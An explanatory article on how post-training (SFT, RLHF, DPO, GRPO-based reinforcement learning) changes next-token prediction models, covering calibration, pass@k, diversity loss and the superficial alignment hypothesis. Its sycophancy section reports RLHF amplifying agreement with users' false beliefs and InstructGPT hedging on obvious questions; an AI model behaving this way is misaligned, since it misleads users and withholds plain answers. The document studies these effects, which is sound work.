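# What Reasoning Training and Post-Training Add to Next-Token Prediction

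## What does next-token prediction teach a model, and which training comes after it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. Developers train them in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict existing text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers train the same network further so that it follows instructions, gives answers people like, works through problems at length and uses tools. Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates new abilities or mostly makes the abilities learned in pretraining more reliable. They also disagree about whether a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right, and how post-training affects that match.

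### Tokens and the loss

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. An English token is usually about a word long, while words in many other languages are split into smaller pieces. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title.

Their running example is the fragment "So long and thanks for". A model might give *all* a probability of 0.44 as the next token, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. Pretraining compares this forecast with the token that really follows. The text itself supplies that token, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token:

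loss = −ln p(true next token | all tokens before it)

The loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 if the next token is *all*, and 2.53 if it is *that*. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how each of the network's weights contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. At the next position, the program supplies the real token regardless of what the model predicted, so a model never continues from its own mistakes during pretraining.

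The same fragment occurs in many documents with different endings. Suppose that *all* follows in 60 percent of cases, *the* in 30 and *your* in 10. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.90. A model that assigns 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 averages 1.26, which is worse than giving each word one third (1.10). The true frequencies give the lowest possible average loss, and the 0.90 that remains is due to the unpredictability of the text itself. The loss therefore pushes the model to match how often each word follows in real text, rather than to predict only the most common one.

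To match frequencies over trillions of tokens, a network has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. Completing the one about the square root of 4 takes arithmetic, and completing the one about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes literary history. Another of their examples refers to a professor as *he*, and a model trained on many such sentences learns the biases of its sources along with the facts.

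A model trained only on next-token prediction is a base model. It continues text, and an answer is one of several ways to continue a question. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a sentence that breaks off before the name of the US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds his dates in office and stops. In Ivison's slides, *Language Model Post-Training*, a base model given "What is 2+2?" produces a series of other arithmetic questions before working out that the answer is 4. Both base models could produce the correct answer, but they had not learned to give it and stop.

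### Sampling and temperature

The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers on different tries.

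Temperature, written τ, is a number by which the program divides every logit before the softmax. A value below 1 widens the gaps between scores and favours the front-runners, and a value above 1 flattens them. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the four tokens above:

| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
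| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

When the temperature τ is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and the text becomes generic and repetitive. At τ = 1, unlikely tokens are individually rare, but there are so many of them that some get picked and produce strange sentences. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so lowering it can make a model's output far more consistent without teaching the model anything.

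### The later stages and their signals

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data and intermediate versions for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes about 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pretraining for the 32-billion-parameter version. In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token of existing text, using another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further 100 billion tokens then train it to handle long documents. The developers deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix. A current base model may therefore have seen many assistant-style answers before post-training begins, which complicates comparisons of the model before and after it.

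Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses the next-token loss, but the data are prompts with chosen example answers, and the loss counts only the answer tokens. In preference training, people or another model mark one of two answers as better, and training makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate reward model that learns to score answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs.

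Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own complete attempts, called rollouts. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final number with the known answer or running tests on the code, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. Distillation trains a student model on a signal from another model, the teacher. In its simplest form, which *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) describes, the student does SFT on the teacher's rollouts. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token, which gives a much denser signal than one pass or fail per attempt.

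Distillation has no fixed place in the order. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between Lambert and a former Olmo colleague, describes how several developers began in 2026 to train separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then distil them all into one general model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced this method and found that the merged student matched or beat its strongest teacher in most domains. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten specialists. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines only two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does not use this method. Timbers adds that most leading recipes have dropped DPO and moved preferences into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage. Olmo's sequence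 is therefore a good guide to the training signals, but it poorly describes how the strongest open models are now trained, and closed laboratories publish far less about their methods.

Pretraining still takes most of the training time, but later stages are taking a growing share. Olmo 3 Think 32B took roughly 56 days to train. Ettinger and colleagues attribute about 47 of those days to pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage together, and about nine to everything after. For its successor, Olmo 3.1, the reinforcement learning run alone took about 28 days on 224 processors, according to Lambert, and performance was still rising when the run had to stop.

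### Matching text and earning reward

A post-trained model still emits one token at a time from a softmax over a vocabulary, but training has optimised the probabilities for a different goal. Suppose that 70 percent of the pages that pose a certain question go on to the right answer, and 30 percent to a popular wrong one. Next-token prediction minimises cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward equals the probability of the right answer, so maximising it raises that probability past 0.7 towards 1. If a reward model favoured the wrong answer, training would raise that answer's probability in the same way. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which weakens this effect. Mid-training and SFT still train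 the model to match selected text, while preference training and RLVR optimise for reward.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models predict ordinary text worse than base models do. Even after both kinds of model received more next-token training on the kinds of text in the test, the RLHF models had trouble regaining the ability. This was true even for chat and instruction text, which resembles what RLHF had adapted them to. The experiment could not determine whether the RLHF models had lost the ability or whether it was only hard to reach.

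### One attempt or many: pass@k

Each attempt is a random draw, so whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, so pass@1 is the share solved with a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 hand-written problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

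Making exactly k attempts and looking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83 from the observed success rate of 0.3 gives a biased estimate, which is too low on average because errors in the observed rate do not cancel when the failure rate is raised to the fifth power. The combinatorial formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws for the same prompt.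 *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that violate this assumption by counting the test cases of one submission as separate attempts.

If each of 256 independent attempts has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. That is nearly the same score as in the first example, even though this model fails 99 times in 100. A high pass@k at large k shows that the model can produce correct answers, but it doesn't help a user who gets only one answer unless something can pick out a correct attempt.

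The Codex experiments illustrate how hard it is to pick a correct program from many attempts. A version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the tests themselves chose the sample, and 44.5 percent when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen. The model's own probabilities held some information about which attempts were right, but not very much. The best sampling temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one smaller model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since variety among the attempts helps only when there are many of them.

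### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when confidence agrees with the actual rate of being right: of all answers given at 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are correct. Two numbers measure how far a model falls short, and lower is better for both. For the calibration error, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Ten invented forecasts show the difference:

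| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error at a constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | 0.36 |
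| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.225 | 0.240 |

At 0.9 confidence, four answers in five are right, a gap of 0.1. At 0.6, two in five are right, a gap of 0.2. The calibration error is therefore 0.15. A forecaster who gives 0.6 every time has a calibration error of zero, because six of the ten answers are right, but that number doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The constant forecaster's Brier score is slightly worse for this reason. Correcting the original two confidence levels to 0.8 and 0.4 would reduce the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.20.

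A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability. The same is true of cross-entropy, which is the pretraining loss. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards calibration, at least about which token comes next, but a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer alone does not.

### Where a model's uncertainty can lie

A language model's confidence can be measured in three ways, the first of which is the spread of its sampled answers. If someone asks for the capital of Australia ten times and seven replies mean Canberra while three mean Sydney, the semantic confidence in Canberra is 0.7. Replies must be grouped by meaning because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording alone may be improbable. This method requires a separate run for each sample. A related method takes less compute because it uses the token probabilities from a single run. *Evaluating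 LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses these probabilities to compute scores for parts of a long answer.

Signs of uncertainty can also be found in a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes text. Researchers train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct. This adds almost no computation but requires access to the activations, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest systems. Probes are useful because, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), activations can carry signals of truthfulness that do not appear in the text.

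The third place to look for a model's confidence is in its words, such as "I am 80 percent sure". Any chatbot can give this verbalized confidence, but it varies with the phrasing of the request, and the model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that such statements may be calibrated over many questions without reliably representing the model's internal state on a particular one, much like the constant forecaster's predictions. The three signals can also disagree. A model that gives the same answer in seven of ten samples may still write that it is 99 percent sure, and lowering the temperature would move the seven towards ten without changing the model's weights.

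## How do instruction and preference training change a model's answers?

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed two models a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what its list C was for. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, continued the text as if it were an exam paper and wrote four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by SFT and RLHF, explained that the list stores values of the coefficient while the function runs. This explanation was slightly wrong, but it addressed the question. GPT-3 also addressed the question on about half of its attempts.

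*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual ways base models fail when asked questions. The models repeat the question, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find unhelpful.

### Supervised fine-tuning and the chat template

In SFT, people or stronger models write the example answers, and the loss is a sum over the tokens of each answer:

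loss = −Σ ln p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

In these examples an answer always follows the question, and the text stops when the answer is complete. Training therefore makes the model less likely to follow a question with a second question or a list of options.

A language model reads one unbroken run of tokens, so it needs some sign of who is speaking. The chat template is a fixed pattern in which special tokens mark the beginning and end of each speaker's turn, and every SFT example follows it. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the program wraps it in the same markers and adds the one that opens the assistant's turn, which makes a reply the most likely continuation. When the model produces the end-of-turn marker, the program stops sampling. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) created a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-text token might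 have carried over other meanings from pretraining.

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data covered about 13,000 prompts. The model trained on this data 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting answers outside the training set, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes. Preference training directly optimizes for such ratings.

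### Turning comparisons into a reward

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs.

A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for these choices. It is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

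P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.5. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is 0.73, and if it is 2 higher, the chance is 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice people made.

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A comparison also doesn't record whether both answers were false, and the labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels weren't in their training data 69.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as contractors agreed with one another.

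### Maximising reward under a penalty

In the last step of RLHF, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

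The reference model is usually the SFT model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of ln(trained model's probability / reference model's probability). The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the model could end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

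This problem has an exact solution:

best probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula is the best solution because the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the formula. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two agree.

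Suppose the reference model gives a popular wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right answer 0.3. The wrong answer earns a reward of 0 and the right one earns 1, with β = 0.5. The numerators are 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.70 and 0.3 × e² = 2.22. Their sum is 2.92, so the best probabilities are 0.24 and 0.76, which give an objective of 0.54. Leaving the model unchanged would give 0.30, and always giving the right answer would give only 0.40, because the penalty for moving that far from the reference model is 0.60. At β = 0.1, the same rewards would raise the best probability for the right answer to 0.9999.

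An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because training multiplies the starting probability. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so in practice training can make even a very unlikely answer more likely, but only by a limited factor. With β = 0.1 and a reward lead of 1, the odds of an answer rise about 22,000-fold, which takes it from one in a billion to about one in 45,000. Training can only reinforce such an answer if the model happens to sample it.

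### DPO

DPO reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for the reward:

reward = β ln(best probability / reference probability) + β ln Z

Computing Z would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two language models can calculate:

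DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln[p(winner) / p_ref(winner)] − β ln[p(loser) / p_ref(loser)] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The shift in the language model's own probabilities serves as the reward. In the example with two answers, 0.5 × ln(0.76/0.3) − 0.5 × ln(0.24/0.7) comes to 1, the reward difference that the example started from.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO performed as well as PPO or better. Lambert, who has used DPO in several open models, estimates that it achieves 80 percent or more of the final performance with far less computing and engineering. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO uses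 scores for new answers that the model generates during training.

### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions, the figure fell to 71 percent, so prompting alone closed part of the gap. The contractors also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so these preferences mostly reflect how well each model used the knowledge it had.

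On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both kinds of request were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It often replied to the non-English instructions in English. SFT and RLHF together used less than 2 percent as much computing power as pretraining.

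After PPO, the model also did worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates recovered much of the lost performance. A larger KL penalty did not, and it also reduced reward considerably.

### Is the change superficial?

InstructGPT's gains took little further training, which suggested that the base model already had most of what it needed. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues stated this idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They tested the hypothesis by training LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, without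 preference training. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model, LIMA, to be as good as or better than GPT-4 in 43 percent of cases, and as good as or better than DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent.

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the token probabilities. A chat model wrote an answer, always taking its most likely token. At every position, they gave its base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. Most of the tokens outside the top three were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they were concentrated near the start of the answer. The two models mostly agreed on facts, such as the name of a dog breed.

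This comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is when it writes alone, because at each step it is given the chat model's reply so far. A few early tokens can also determine whether a reply answers the question, refuses or drifts off topic. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models by themselves, using a fixed prompt with three example answers in an assistant's style. On their test of 1,000 instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B with this prompt matched or beat the chat versions. For ordinary chat, the base models of 2023 seem to have needed little more than a prompt of this kind.

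Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) got a different result for mathematics in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They trained one copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy only 0.24 percent. Preference comparisons like those used to support LIMA can therefore reward a chatty style over a correct answer.

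Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. Formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, so a handful isn't always enough. The extra examples may not have created a new ability, though, because accuracy on a single attempt also rises when a model becomes more reliable at something it could already do.

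*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adjusted only the last step, in which a model turns its internal state into token probabilities. This reproduced training's effects on safety and toxic language, but left a clear gap in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built on popular misconceptions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the hypothesis since then in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. It stores text in compressed form, using the model's predictions, so a token that the model gave probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. Text to which the model gives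 high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Before any adaptation, the three pretrained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. A 151-kilobyte program brought it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The researchers object that looking only at the network's last step, as the 2025 work did, is an arbitrary test of what a model knows. Using their own measure, they found much shorter and better ways to adapt the same kind of model.

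They then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, and the pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs larger than about one kilobyte barely improved either model's score. So post-training made performance that was already reachable much easier to reach. But it also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, higher than any program in the search achieved with the pretrained model. The search may have missed a shorter or better program, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, so this gap doesn't show whether post-training added an ability the pretrained model lacked.

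Most of these results fit what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, which says that the base model sets a ceiling and post-training brings the model closer to it. The gains can be large. Changing only the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average test score from 38.4 to 45.6 in four months. "Superficial" describes changes in tone and format well, but it is misleading for mathematics, where a few hundred bytes can more than double the score. Lambert leaves open whether long runs of reinforcement learning raise the ceiling itself.

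### Less varied answers

Post-trained models tend to give more similar answers when asked the same question many times. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF improved models' performance on unfamiliar inputs more than SFT did, but made their output less diverse. Summaries of the same text became more alike, and so did summaries of different texts.

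The formula for the optimum accounts for part of this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly over-represent the majority when people disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A, 40 percent prefer B, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The Bradley-Terry reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At β = 0.1, the upper end of the usual range, the optimal model gives A 98 percent of the time. The KL penalty, which is meant to preserve variety, preserves little of it at such values of β. The same sharpening also damages calibration, because it makes models confident whether or not they are right.

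Preference training is only one of the causes of reduced diversity in a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 kinds of task, drawing 16 answers to each prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between vectors representing the answers' meanings. For models that write out their reasoning, they compared only the final answers. The Think version learned its reasoning in SFT from the outputs of just two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the Think version after SFT and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

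| Version | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks. Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the narrow set of teachers. That is plausible, but the two versions also had different starting points, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that SFT can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

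Too much SFT on the same examples can narrow a model as well. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), prolonged training raised single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics test only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent. The gain from allowing many attempts shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 percentage points, so the model solved fewer problems over many attempts than it had before.

Some of the variety a model loses in training consists of wrong answers. If a model used to give six different wrong answers to a sum and now always gives the right one, its answers are less diverse but better. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. A narrower range of correct answers accounted for less than 10 percent of the lost diversity on one programming test, about 60 percent in mathematics, and 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions.

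The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. A model acting as judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's in over 97 percent of comparisons, but those stories differed from one another far less in meaning than the base model's did. Their vocabulary was more varied, so a reader who saw only one or two might not notice the similarity. RL-Zero's stories kept nearly all the base model's variety, but the judge rated them no better than the base model's.

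Less variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was still more accurate overall, since it was right 93 percent of the time on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test. Turning off Think's written reasoning lowered its accuracy but did not restore the variety.

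### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken view they just stated. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier work, including by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after RLHF. The suggested cause is that people who compare answers tend to favour the agreeable one. Most tests only measure where sycophancy occurs, so they can't confirm that cause.

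The optimum formula shows that preference training can amplify a slight leaning among raters in either direction, so its effect on sycophancy depends heavily on who compares the answers and what they are told to reward. As an invented example, suppose that a user states a false belief, and the SFT model agrees with it 30 percent of the time and corrects it 70 percent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 percent of comparisons, its reward lead is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. At β = 0.1, the optimal model then agrees 76 percent of the time. If the raters instead preferred the correction 55 to 45, agreement would fall to about 5 percent.

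InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises and sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises, an explanation that doesn't require the model to prefer agreement. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. They traced the hedging to their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. The reward model had apparently learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious.

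## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model of InstructGPT with a program that checks each answer, so people do not have to write or rank solutions. The program does not grade the reasoning before the answer, so training reinforces any text that makes a correct answer more likely.

### From a prompt to an update

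A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its first reasoning models. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the attempt's advantage:

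A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

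Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Training favors useful steps only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the ones that succeed.

The full objective, which training maximises, is

average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

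Here ρ is the probability of the text under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Implementations usually compute this ratio for each token. Generating attempts is slow, so developers make several updates from each batch, and the ratio drifts from its starting value of 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful attempt from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full.

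DeepSeek set ε to 10 in one stage of R1's training, so very little was clipped. It found that lower values removed the training signal from many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable. It also set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, which let the model change a lot from its starting point.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates advantages with a second network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its predictions are hard to make when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics test, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed less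 computation and tuning.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts are wrong, the average reward is 0 and so is every difference from it. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the reward. The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts are right. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these zero-advantage groups in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

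Groups in which every attempt succeeds are common on easy problems, and groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard ones. If the model solves a problem on 25 percent of attempts, all eight attempts in a group fail 10 percent of the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, all eight fail 92 percent of the time, and doubling the group to 16 lowers that only to 85 percent. Hard problems therefore contribute the least to training, even though the model has the most to learn from them. This is one reason to doubt that RLVR alone widens the set of problems a model can solve.

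Developers can drop problems that are far too hard or too easy, but then the model never learns the hard ones. Cai and colleagues instead estimate each problem's difficulty from up to 256 attempts. They pick about 20 problems near the limit of what the model can do, have a stronger model write worked solutions, and train the original model on these solutions with SFT. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, and the model should now occasionally solve some of the problems it always failed before. When unsolved problems dominate the data, Cai and colleagues mix in easier ones so that the batches still provide a training signal.

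### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In its cleanest experiment, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Half of the reward was for the right answer and half for using the tags. The reward didn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a sound solution.

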